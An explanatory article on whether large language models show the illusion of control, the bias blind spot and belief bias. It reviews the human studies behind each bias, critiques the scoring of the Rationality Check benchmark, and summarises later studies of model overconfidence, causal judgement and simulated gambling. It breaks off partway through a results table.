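# Illusion of control, bias blind spot and belief bias in large language models

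## What are the three biases, and what are theoretical and practical rationality?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated norm, such as logic or probability theory. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the idea famous in the 1970s with their studies of how people estimate probabilities, and psychologists have catalogued many more biases since. Researchers now look for the same errors in large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

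The illusion of control is overestimating one's influence over an outcome or one's chance of success. The bias blind spot is rating oneself, without good grounds, as less prone to bias than others. Belief bias is letting the believability of a conclusion affect one's judgement of whether it follows from the premises. Philosophers distinguish theoretical rationality, which concerns beliefs, from practical rationality, which concerns actions.

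### Why a claim of bias needs a norm

Psychologists usually use "bias" in a more technical sense than the everyday one of unfairness. Hahn and Harris explain in *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (2014) that, in the research tradition Tversky and Kahneman founded, a bias is a systematic deviation from the standards of probability theory and expected utility theory (roughly, the theory that one should pick the option whose possible results are worth most on average). The normative answer in a given test is the answer that is correct under the chosen norm, and researchers have to establish it before they can call a response biased.

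*CogBias* (2026), a study of biases in language models, gives the example of a model that puts the probability of a disease at 90% when the correct figure is 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 person in 100 has the disease, and that a set of symptoms appears in 90% of the sick and 8% of the healthy. Out of 10,000 people, 90 sick and 792 healthy people have the symptoms, so someone with the symptoms has a 90 in 882 chance of being ill, or about 10%. This calculation applies Bayes' rule, the part of probability theory that governs how evidence should change a belief. The 90% answer is a mistake only because it differs from the answer this rule gives.

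Judgements can lean consistently in one direction without being wrong. A doctor who reads mammograms can set a low threshold for calling patients back, which catches more cancers but also alarms more healthy people. The best threshold depends on how common the cancer is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Hahn and Harris use this case to argue that a threshold can be biased in the statistical sense and still be the rational choice. To establish a harmful bias, they argue, researchers must show that the judgements are wrong on average and across a wide range of situations, and that the error does harm. An occasional wrong answer falls well short of that standard, and they suggest that most of the research on people does too.

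The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias, in his general theory, as a systematic departure from a norm. The theory covers both a coin that lands heads too often and a referee who favours one team. A review of his book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the theory is too broad. A referee who misunderstands one rule of basketball, and so makes the same wrong call against both teams, departs from the rules systematically, but most people would call that referee incompetent rather than biased. This seems right about ordinary English, but in the technical usage any consistent error against the norm counts as a bias, whatever produced it, while random errors that cancel out do not.

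### Three studies of people

Ellen Langer named the illusion of control in 1975. In her best-known experiment, which Clark and Wohl (2021) describe in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, office workers could buy a $1 lottery ticket, which was a card with a football player on it. Of the buyers, 27 picked their card from an array and 26 took the card the experimenter handed them. Shortly before the draw, Langer offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had picked their card wanted $8.67 on average and those who had been handed one wanted $1.96, although picking a card cannot raise its chance of winning. Price measures expected success only indirectly, but another of her experiments had a clearer right answer, because people could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Among those who had learned their three numbers over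 successive days, 64% kept the old ticket, compared with 32% of those who had learned all three at once. In an everyday example, a person late for a meeting keeps pressing the "door close" button in a lift despite knowing that the building's managers have disabled it. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) dispute that the act of choosing causes any illusion of control.

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) named the bias blind spot in *The Bias Blind Spot*. They had 24 Stanford students read neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and rate how strongly they and the average American showed each one. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Students at a selective university might in fact be less biased than the average American, so Pronin and colleagues asked the next year's class to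 compare themselves with their classmates, since the members of a class cannot on average be less biased than the class average. These students still rated themselves as less biased, though the gap was smaller, at 5.05 against 5.85.

Telling people about a bias did not help much either. In a further study by Pronin and colleagues, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than their average peer on traits such as objectivity and selfishness. All of them then read a description of this tendency, which said that 70 to 80% of people show it. Only 24% of the 79 accepted that their ratings had been too flattering, while 63% stood by the ratings and 13% thought them too modest. The blind spot is also common in political arguments, where people think ideology distorts the other side's view of the news but see their own view as simply what happened. *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance*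 reviews later research that has found the blind spot in children, across cultures, and in medicine and law.

The standard reference for belief bias is *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). It used syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion about two categories from two premises. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. For example, the premises "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive" imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the inexpensive ones cannot be addictive. This argument is valid even though its conclusion sounds false. The reversed conclusion, "some addictive things are not cigarettes", sounds true but does not follow, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette.

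Evans and colleagues hid such arguments in passages of about 80 words, written like newspaper articles, and gave four of them to each of 24 students. The instructions told the students to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The students accepted the conclusions at these rates:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
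|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

The logically correct answer is "yes" throughout the first row and "no" throughout the second. The students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but only 27% of the time when they conflicted. Belief changed acceptance by 84 points for invalid arguments and 46 points for valid ones. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* credits the experiment with establishing that belief has a larger effect on invalid arguments, a pattern psychologists have studied ever since. Outside the laboratory, a voter who already favours a policy might accept a bad argument for it but quickly notice the flaw in an equally bad argument against it.

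### Theoretical and practical rationality

Theoretical rationality, also called epistemic rationality, means holding beliefs that fit the evidence and one another. Practical rationality, or instrumental rationality, means choosing actions that serve one's goals given one's beliefs. Psychologists use much the same definitions, and the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* includes both in its definition of rational thinking. *Practical Reason*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes them as two systems of norms. Reasons for a belief make it more likely to be true, and weighing them changes what one believes, whereas reasons for an action make it worth doing, and weighing them changes what one intends.

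A person can be theoretically rational and practically irrational at the same time. A roulette wheel with one zero has 37 pockets, of which 18 are red. Someone who bets $10 on red wins $10 with probability 18/37 and loses $10 with probability 19/37, for an average loss of about 27 cents a bet. Suppose that a gambler knows all this, wants only to leave with more money, and places the bet anyway. The gambler's beliefs are sound, but the bet is practically irrational because, on average, it works against the gambler's only goal. If the gambler had wanted an evening's entertainment and thought 27 cents a fair price for it, the bet might not be irrational, so practical rationality depends on the goal as well as the odds.

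A similar gap appears in real gambling. Clark and Wohl report a trial in which Williams and Connolly added the mathematics of gambling to an undergraduate statistics course. The students did better in the end-of-term test, but their gambling did not change. Philosophers discuss a sharper version of this gap, called weakness of will, in which people act against their own judgement of what they should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they ought to get back to a conference paper. Conversely, a traveller who trusts a horoscope against all the evidence, and cancels a flight because of it, may be acting sensibly on a foolish belief. The three biases are hard to sort into failures of theoretical and practical rationality, and researchers disagree about where each belongs.

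### How developers build a chat model

A chat model starts as a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the network on an enormous amount of text, broken into short chunks called tokens. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the network's numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. People wrote most of that text. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), a study of 45 models, infers that models trained to reproduce human language will tend to reproduce human-like biases.

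A network at this stage continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with a list of further questions. Developers fix this with instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. They then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that human raters prefer. In the usual form, raters compare responses to the same request, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the chat model towards responses that the second network scores highly. Raters do not always prefer the correct response. *CogBias* therefore classes some model biases separately, such as a pull towards agreeable or wordy answers, as products of training rather than reflections of human habits of thought.

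Many recent models go through one more training stage, in which developers set problems with checkable answers, typically in mathematics and programming, and reward the model when its written working ends in the right answer. This produces a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that improvements in capability increasingly come from the stages after pretraining. The chat models of 2023 had no such reasoning stage, so test results from that year come from a rather different kind of system.

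### What it means to give a model a psychological test

To give a language model a psychological test, researchers usually enter a scenario or questionnaire as the prompt and score the reply much as if a person had given it. Some tests need almost no change. For example, the later blind spot questionnaire in *Bias blind spot* can be pasted into a chat window. It has 14 items, each describing a bias. Respondents rate themselves and the average American from 1 to 7 on each item, and the score is the rating for the average American minus the rating for themselves, averaged over the items. Langer's lottery needs more adaptation, because the office workers held a card they had paid a dollar for, whereas a model receives only a description of a card.

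For many other biases, researchers write short decision problems with a fixed set of options. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) gives a score of 1 to the fully biased option, 0 to the normative option, and 0.5 to an option that either kind of reasoning could explain, then averages the scores over about 150 scenarios for each combination of conditions. *CogBias* uses pairs of prompts, one neutral and one with a feature that tends to induce the bias, and compares the answers with a right answer that the researchers can compute. A model that gets both prompts wrong may just be bad at the task, but a model that gets only the second wrong has responded to the added feature.

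Running one model 24 times on the same prompt also differs from testing Pronin's 24 students, who had separate histories. All 24 runs draw from the same set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. In *The Bias is in the Details*, more specific prompts reduced the measured bias by up to 14.9%. A score therefore describes a model under a particular wording and particular settings, and a more general conclusion requires testing several wordings.

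In all of this work, "bias" describes behaviour and does not assume that a model has mental processes, human-like or otherwise. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, uses the term in the same neutral way and defines biases as unexpected but systematic deviations from the best possible performance on a task. It also gives an example of a mistake that both people and models make. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's, and early or smaller language models often did the same.

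A model and a person may give the same answer, but this doesn't show that the answers have the same cause. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish competence, the abilities a system has, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. They illustrate the distinction with the trouble language models have had counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the individual letters. A person's miscount would have a different cause.

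## Which study found all three biases in advanced chat models, and how strong is its evidence?

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, gave 20 language models a large collection of questionnaires, puzzles and games. They concluded that advanced models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek struggle with the illusion of control, the bias blind spot and belief bias. They make this claim in a single sentence, and their scores don't fully support it. Of the six models whose bias scores they tabulate, only GPT-4o did worse than people on all three biases. On two of the three, the gap between GPT-4o and people was smaller than the effect of changing a single answer.

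### What the benchmark covers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. Zhou and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, built theirs largely from tests that other researchers had already used on people. They sorted the tests into six domains: psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and collective rationality.

In the psychology domain, a model rates how far it agrees with sentences such as "I frequently examine my feelings". The cognitive science domain, which includes all three biases discussed here, contains reasoning puzzles, questionnaires about thinking styles, and tests of five biases. The decision-making tests cover further biases. One question describes a study of 995 nurses and 5 doctors, then a randomly chosen participant who has a nice house in a fancy neighbourhood and a strong interest in politics. The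 normative answer is that this person is more likely to be a nurse, because nurses outnumber doctors by 199 to 1 and the description is far too weak as evidence to outweigh that.

The economics domain covers attitudes to money, risk and delay. In the game theory domain, copies of the same model play against each other. In the collective rationality domain, groups of copies try to cooperate or to reach better answers than a single copy would.

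The 20 models date from 2022 to 2024 and include OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude Instant, Meta's Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2.5. Zhou and colleagues gave them the human questionnaires and told them to act like a participant in a survey. They then converted every result to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most rational, so a higher score on the bias tests means less bias. They took the human averages from earlier studies rather than testing people themselves.

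The tests share a scale, but they are less alike than this suggests because each has its own standard for a good answer. One economics question offers a choice between nothing and a lottery with an equal chance of winning $80 or losing $50. The lottery is worth $15 on average, and a model that turns it down loses marks for loss aversion. A questionnaire in the same domain gives higher marks for less willingness to take risks. A model that avoided every risk would therefore lose marks on the lottery and gain them on the questionnaire. This makes an average over such tests hard to interpret, and the scores on single biases are more informative.

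Most of the results favored the models. Advanced models beat the human averages on several reasoning tests, although people kept an advantage in inductive, deductive and causal reasoning, and most models did worse than people in the game theory domain. Models generally did better than people on the five biases in the cognitive science domain, and Bard, a model from 2023, beat the human average on all five. The result for DeepSeek and GPT-4o is an exception to this pattern. Zhou and colleagues interpret it as a sign that models strong in theoretical rationality still have trouble with practical rationality.

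### Where the three scales come from

For belief bias, Zhou and colleagues used four pairs of syllogisms from Berthet's *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (2021). The syllogisms closely resemble the ones about cigarettes and addictive things that Evans and colleagues gave their students. In each pair, logic and belief agree in one syllogism and conflict in the other. As with the paired prompts of *CogBias*, a respondent counts as biased on a pair only if they get the conflicting syllogism wrong and the agreeing one right.

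Berthet gave the four pairs to 157 first-year students in France, who were biased on 1.5 pairs on average. They were therefore unbiased on 2.5 of the 4 pairs, a score of 0.625. Zhou and colleagues report a human score of 0.63, so these students are very probably their human baseline.

Under this scoring, flipping a coin for every syllogism would earn an average of 0.75, which is better than the students' score. The coin gets the conflicting syllogism wrong half the time and the agreeing one right half the time, so it counts as biased on only a quarter of the pairs. That is fine for a measure of belief bias, since a coin is not influenced by whether a conclusion is believable. But a high score alone can't show that a model reasons well, so readers also need the number of correct answers.

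The four pairs also measure an individual respondent's bias poorly. Psychologists judge a test's reliability partly by whether people who do badly on one item tend to do badly on the others. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, has a maximum of 1, and psychologists generally want at least 0.70. Alpha was −0.15 for Berthet's students, so bias on one pair was not a useful predictor of bias on another. Longer tests have been more reliable. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023), a review of 108 studies, lists reliabilities between 0.65 and 0.82 for belief bias tests with 8 or 16 items. Low reliability matters less for an average over 157 students, because chance errors in individual scores tend to cancel out. A model's score on the four pairs comes from a single respondent, so it doesn't benefit from this averaging.

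The bias blind spot scale is much better. It is the 14-item questionnaire from *Bias blind spot*, with ratings from 1 to 7 for oneself and for the average American. Berthet and de Gardelle report its reliability as 0.86. A closely related test, used by Mandel, Collins and colleagues in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, illustrates the task. After reading about a bias, respondents answered "To what extent do you believe that you show this effect or tendency?" and then the same question about the average survey respondent.

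Zhou and colleagues explain only in general terms how they converted these ratings to a score between 0 and 1. If they used the simplest conversion, a respondent who sees no difference between itself and the average American would score 1, and one who sees the largest possible difference, 6 points, would score 0. People's score of 0.75 would then correspond to a gap of 1.5 points.

The benchmark is weakest on the illusion of control. Zhou and colleagues took their test from a 2022 survey of behavioural biases by Rieger, Wang, Huang and Hsu. They keep their questionnaires in a public code repository, and the paper prints only sample prompts, none for this bias. *Better-than-average effect*, a page of the online inventory that accompanies Berthet and de Gardelle's review, reproduces three questions from the same survey. In one, respondents rate how much they believe they can control their ability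 to make their chosen investment beat the market, from "not at all" to "pretty much". This may be the question the models received, since it is plainly about control, but the inventory lists it under a different bias. A short test would be typical of the field. Berthet and de Gardelle found that researchers interested in individual differences had measured the illusion of control only with single questions, whose internal consistency cannot be calculated.

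### The scores

The main comparison of 20 models does not include any reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues added some in an appendix: OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B that DeepSeek had trained further on R1's outputs (the "distilled" model in the table). They compared these with GPT-4o, the original Qwen model and DeepSeek-V3, a chat model newer than the V2.5 of the main comparison. The scores on the three biases were as follows, with higher scores meaning less bias:

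| | Belief bias | Bias blind spot | Illusion of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| o1 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Distilled Qwen2.5-32B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

GPT-4o is the only model that scores below people in every column. DeepSeek-V3 has a perfect score on belief bias and matches people on the bias blind spot, so it fails only on the illusion of control. This doesn't contradict what Zhou and colleagues wrote about DeepSeek, because their statement was based on V2.5, whose scores they chart with the rest of the main comparison. But readers who take "DeepSeek" to include V3 will misunderstand its results on two of the three biases.

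The models' ranking also differs from one bias to another. Qwen2.5-32B has the worst score on the bias blind spot and is tied for the worst on belief bias, but it has the only perfect score on the illusion of control. This could happen if the three biases are mostly unrelated, and Berthet found only weak correlations between different biases in people. It would also be expected if some of the scores were largely due to chance.

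The belief bias test's four pairs are too few to distinguish a model that is influenced by belief from one that isn't. GPT-4o scored 0.50, which means it gave biased answers on two of the four pairs, compared with 1.5 for the students. One different answer could have raised its score to 0.75 and put it ahead of them. Answering by coin flip, as in the earlier example, would produce a score of 0.50 or lower about 26% of the time and a perfect 1.00, the score R1 and V3 got, about 32% of the time.

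The gap on the bias blind spot is more robust. On the simple conversion described above, GPT-4o's 0.63 means that it rated the average American about 2.2 points more biased than itself, compared with 1.5 points for people. To close that gap, it would have had to change about ten of its 28 ratings by one point each. The differences between the other leading models and people are much smaller, with V3's advantage of 0.01 equal to roughly one point on one rating. The meaning of GPT-4o's ratings is still somewhat uncertain, because a low score shows a bias only if the self-rating is unjustified. GPT-4o scored above the human average on both of the other biases in the domain, with 1.00 against 0.80 on hindsight bias (seeing past events as more predictable than they were) and 0.67 against 0.33 on regret aversion, so some of the difference it reported between itself and the average American may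 have been real.

### How far one answer moves the illusion-of-control score

Every model in the table scored 0, 0.5 or 1 on the illusion of control, so the test most likely has either two questions or a single question with three possible scores. Scores on other tests in the benchmark also fit the number of questions. The four belief bias pairs produce scores in quarters. The page *Regret aversion* in the online inventory reproduces three questions from the survey by Rieger and colleagues, and all six models scored 0.33 or 0.67 on regret aversion, as they would on a test with three questions. If the illusion of control test had ten questions, its scores would be in tenths, and it would be surprising for all six models to score 0, 0.5 or 1.

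Suppose it has two questions. Then o1, R1 and V3 gave the biased answer to both, GPT-4o and the distilled Qwen gave it to one, and the original Qwen gave it to neither. One different answer would have moved o1 from the bottom of the table to the middle, level with GPT-4o. One more correct answer would have moved GPT-4o from 0.09 below people to 0.41 above them. Each model could score only 0, 0.5 or 1, so none could match the human score of 0.59, which is an average over many people, and a single biased answer was enough to put a model below it.

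A result from a single question is just as fragile. If Zhou and colleagues used the question about beating the market and kept three score levels, a model could move from 0 to 0.5 by answering "to some extent" instead of "pretty much". These two answers are so close that a small change in the prompt might switch a model from one to the other.

Chance can also affect the scores, since a chat model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. A model with an even chance of giving the biased answer to each of two questions would score 0 on a quarter of its runs, 0.5 on half and 1 on the remaining quarter, so it could produce every score in the column. Even a model that got such questions right three times out of four would score 0 on one run in 16. Zhou and colleagues report one figure for each model, without a margin of error, so the table doesn't show how much the scores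 would vary between runs.

If o1, R1 and V3 each had an even chance of giving the biased answer, and their answers were independent, all three would score 0 only once in 64 attempts. Together, the three zeros are therefore reasonable evidence that these models lean towards the biased answer on the questions they received, but weaker evidence that they overestimate their control in general. R1 and V3 come from the same company, so their answers may not be independent. More importantly, three models that answer the same one or two questions in the same way might only share a view of one topic, such as investing. To separate a general illusion of control from a habit on one topic, researchers need questions about many kinds of events, including some that the respondent really can control.

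The same coarseness affects the benchmark's overall scores. For the cognitive science domain, Zhou and colleagues average 17 test scores with equal weight, so the one or two questions on the illusion of control count for as much as the 100 questions on deductive reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 has the highest average at 0.79, followed by o1 at 0.77 and R1 at 0.75, compared with 0.58 for people. One different answer on the illusion of control would add 0.5 divided by 17, or about 0.03, to o1's average and put it in first place. About half of V3's lead over R1 comes from regret aversion, where the two models' scores differ by what looks like a single question. The averages show that the models did better than the human baselines overall, but they are too coarse to show which of the leading models is the most rational.

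### What results from these models can show

All of these models are old by December 2026. Zhou and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the reasoning models in the appendix are among the earliest of their kind. Developers have since replaced them several times, so the scores don't measure how biased current models are. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 do better than GPT-4o on belief bias but worse on the illusion of control, and the tests for both biases are too short to show whether models are becoming more or less biased.

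The study does show an otherwise strong model giving biased answers. GPT-4o answered every question correctly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers on which people averaged 0.21, but it was biased on two of the four pairs of syllogisms. Good performance on one set of reasoning problems therefore did not guarantee resistance to belief bias, at least in a model from 2024. Some of the perfect scores may be misleading, because the syllogisms come from published research and the benchmark's check for contamination covered only three other tests.

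The study's bias blind spot results are a usable measurement of how some 2024 models rated themselves, but its results on belief bias and the illusion of control only justify running a longer test. In a belief bias test with 100 pairs, each pair would change the score by 0.01 instead of 0.25, so the 0.13 by which GPT-4o scored below people would amount to about 13 pairs.

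## Do models overestimate their control over events?

Studies from 2026 confirm that language models often overestimate their chance of success at tasks they carry out themselves. There is much less evidence that they overestimate their influence over chance events such as a lottery draw, the error Langer described in people.

Zhou and colleagues used a very short test for this bias, but other researchers have run far longer ones. They have asked models to estimate a probability already given in the prompt, to judge a treatment from patient records, and to gamble on a simulated slot machine.

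### Estimating a chance that the prompt already states

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models from that year for 30 biases. The researchers wrote a template for each bias, and GPT-4o filled in the details five times for each of 200 management scenarios, giving 1,000 tests per bias.

The illusion of control test puts the model in the role of a recent hire supervising a business activity that typically succeeds 50% of the time. The model estimates its own chance of success in steps of 10 percentage points. Four versions of the prompt each add one feature that Langer linked to the illusion: competition with others, freedom to choose how to run the activity, familiarity with it, or deep involvement in it. A fifth version adds none of these. Malberg and colleagues count any estimate above 50% as bias.

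They convert the answers to a score between −1 and 1. For most of their tests the formula is:

score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are a model's answers to two versions of a question, and k is either 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model shows the same bias as people. A more general form first subtracts a reference value from each answer. The simplest way to apply the formula to the illusion of control is to use the stated 50% as the second answer. A model that answers 60% then scores (60 − 50) / 60, or about 0.17. An answer of 50% scores 0, and an answer of 100% scores only 0.5.

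GPT-4o scored 0.15, which a model would get by answering 60% nine times out of ten and 50% otherwise. The illusion of control ranks 14th in the results chart, which orders the biases by their average over the 20 models. Its average is therefore no higher than the tenth-ranked bias's 0.24, which would correspond to a typical answer between 60% and 70%. The models' estimates were modestly too high, if at all.

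The doubt arises because Langer's features do not affect the odds of a lottery but often affect results in business. Suppose half of all supervisors know the activity well and succeed 60% of the time, while the other half are new to it and succeed 40% of the time. The overall success rate is then 50%, but the correct answer for a supervisor who knows the activity well is 60%, which Malberg and colleagues would count as biased. Freedom and involvement could also raise the real chance of success, and competition could lower it. Only the version without an added feature has a clear correct answer, and the published scores combine all five versions. If the outcome were a random draw, 50% would be correct in every version.

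The excess may also be unrelated to control. GPT-4o scored almost the same, 0.14, on a separate optimism test, which compared its estimates of how likely an event was to happen to itself and to someone else. A model that answers as a newly hired manager may just reproduce how confidently people write about new managers.

### Lottery tickets and the dispute over choice

Psychologists have asked people a question that has a clearer right answer. Respondents imagine that they hold a lottery ticket with their own lucky numbers, and say whether they would exchange it for two tickets with numbers from a computer. Anyone who refuses counts as biased. If each ticket has a one in a million chance of winning and the two computer tickets carry different numbers, the exchange raises the chance to two in a million, so a person who only wants to win should accept.

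People may refuse the exchange for reasons other than an illusion of control. Klusowski and colleagues raise two alternative explanations for Langer's original results, and both apply here. People may like their own ticket more, as some of Langer's office workers may have liked the football player on their card. They may also expect to regret the exchange if the ticket they gave away won. A model has no favourite numbers and can't win the prize, so its answer would mainly show whether it recognises that two tickets are better than one.

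Klusowski and colleagues base their doubts about the effect of choice on 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first seven, some people chose their own lottery numbers or colours and others received random ones. The choosers were no more confident of winning. In one of these experiments, choosers rated their chance at 5.49 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 5.45 for the others. A later experiment tested whether the measures could detect a real difference. When all the numbers had the same odds, both groups bet an average of 18 cents. When some numbers had better odds, choosers bet an average of 25 cents and the others 20.

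Choosers looked overconfident in experiments where participants estimated the chance that each of several identical boxes held the one dollar hidden among them. With three boxes, choosers gave their own box a 35.6% chance on average, compared with 32.1% among people who had received a random box. Klusowski and colleagues argue that choosing did not cause this difference, because people choose the box they already think is most likely to win. For example, someone who thinks from the start that the middle box has a 50% chance and the others 25% each would choose the middle box and report 50%, but would report 33% on average if given a random box.

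Two further experiments supported this explanation. Before choosing or receiving a box, 33% of participants in one experiment and 26% in the other rated the boxes' chances of winning as unequal, although they had been clearly told the chances were equal. Choosing a box did not raise participants' estimates for the box they thought most likely to win. The experiments do not show whether competition, familiarity or involvement causes an illusion of control.

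A test of choice in language models could have the same problem. Models tend to favour some answer positions over others, which is why Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in half of their tests. A model might therefore choose the ticket in its favoured position and also give that ticket the highest chance of winning. Researchers could check for this by asking the model to estimate every ticket's chance before it chooses one.

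The appearance of choice can affect a model's answers. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him. The ratings moved towards the essay's position, and they moved much further when the prompt had let the model pick its side. The experiment measured a change of attitude rather than an estimate of influence over an event, so it doesn't show an illusion of control. However, the result makes a well-controlled test of choice worth running.

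### Judging a treatment that makes no difference

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, adapted a standard psychological task called contingency judgement. A person sees a series of cases in which a possible cause is present or absent and an outcome does or doesn't follow. The contingency is the chance of the outcome with the cause minus the chance without it. If 40 of 100 patients who took a pill recovered, and so did 40 of 100 who didn't, the contingency is 40/100 − 40/100 = 0. The pill made no difference, but someone who notices only the 40 patients who took it and recovered may conclude it works.

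Carro and colleagues generated 1,000 scenarios with zero contingency, each of which listed between 20 and 100 patients. Some treatments were invented or unnamed, some came from alternative medicine, and some were established drugs such as paracetamol. The prompt cast the model as a doctor or medical researcher and asked how effective the treatment was, from 0 to 100. With 0 as the normative answer, all three models rated the treatments far too highly:

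| | Mean rating | Share of zero ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

This error is an illusion of causality, the perception of a cause where there is none. An illusion of control is the narrower case in which the supposed cause is one's own action. In an earlier study, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) explain that people can do the task passively, by watching, or actively, by deciding in each case whether to apply the cause. The models did it passively, reading about patients whom someone else had treated, so a model that overrated the drug was not overrating its own influence. To test for an illusion of control, researchers could let the model decide which patients receive the drug and then ask it the same question.

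The rating scale probably inflates the results. The correct rating, 0, is also the lowest, so every error raises the average. A model that answered 0 half the time and 50 the other half would average 25. The prompt also describes 50 as "quite effective" and offers no label for a slight effect or for insufficient evidence. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid the ends of a scale. They also told the models to reply with only a number, so these models could not work out the two recovery rates before answering.

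Zero is also not always the best answer when the list of patients is short. In one example with 32 patients, 13 of the 26 who took the medicine recovered, and so did 3 of the 6 who didn't. Both rates are 50%, but with only six untreated patients, a drug that raised the recovery rate by 20 percentage points could easily produce similar data. With paracetamol, a doctor would also have good reasons from outside the data to think the drug works. But outside knowledge can't explain most of the result, because the models rated invented and unnamed treatments at least as highly as the others.

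The models looked less biased in a task without a rating scale. In the 2024 study, the same three models wrote news headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about meaningless correlations. Writing as a journalist, GPT-4o-Mini suggested a causal link in 35.4% of its headlines, Gemini in 28.9% and Claude in 17.5%. Earlier research had found this kind of exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. Claude did better than Gemini on the headlines but worse on the ratings, so the models' ranking also depends on the format of the task.

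GPT-4o-Mini's ratings are still hard to justify, since only a few outliers fell below 50. The study did not compare them with ratings of treatments that work. If GPT-4o-Mini rated effective drugs at 95, its 75.7 for useless ones would reflect a high starting point and some sensitivity to the evidence. A rating of 76 for effective drugs would instead mean that the patient records had no effect on its ratings.

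### Playing a losing slot machine

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) studied how models gamble in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*. They use "addiction" to mean a pattern of behaviour and do not claim that models feel cravings. Each of six models started with a simulated $100 and could bet or stop in every round. A bet had a 30% chance of paying back three times the stake, so a $10 bet returned $9 on average (0.3 × $30), a loss of 10%. Stopping before the first bet therefore gave the highest average final balance.

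In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose its own bets, from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each kind. They went bankrupt at these rates:

| | Fixed bets | Self-chosen bets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% |

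Larger bets explain part of the difference. A player with $100 who bets $10 at a time takes at least ten rounds to go bankrupt, while a player who bets everything can go bankrupt in one. When Gemini chose its own bets, about two-fifths of its bankruptcies came from a single large first bet.

Lee and colleagues ran a control to separate the effect of bet size from the effect of being free to choose it. In one group of games, the bet was fixed at $10, $30, $50 or $70. In the other, the model could bet any amount up to the same limit. Averaged over three models, the bankruptcy rate was between 7 and 45 percentage points higher when the model could choose.

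Some of this difference arose because models often refused the large fixed bets. GPT-4o-mini placed a bet in only 36% of the games with a fixed bet of $70. Gemini allows a fairer comparison because it played every game of both kinds at the $70 limit. It went bankrupt in 20% of games with the fixed bet and 62% of games with a free choice. When it could choose, its average bet was smaller ($48 against $65), but it played about twice as many rounds and staked more in total. These results come from a prompt with several additions, including an instruction to set a target and a hint that a hidden pattern might exist. With the plain prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule.

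Lee and colleagues then gave Llama 3.1 8B more freedom one step at a time:

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bet of $70 | 2% | 18% | $67.80 |
| Model picks one bet, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | 45% | $36.60 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $30.90 |
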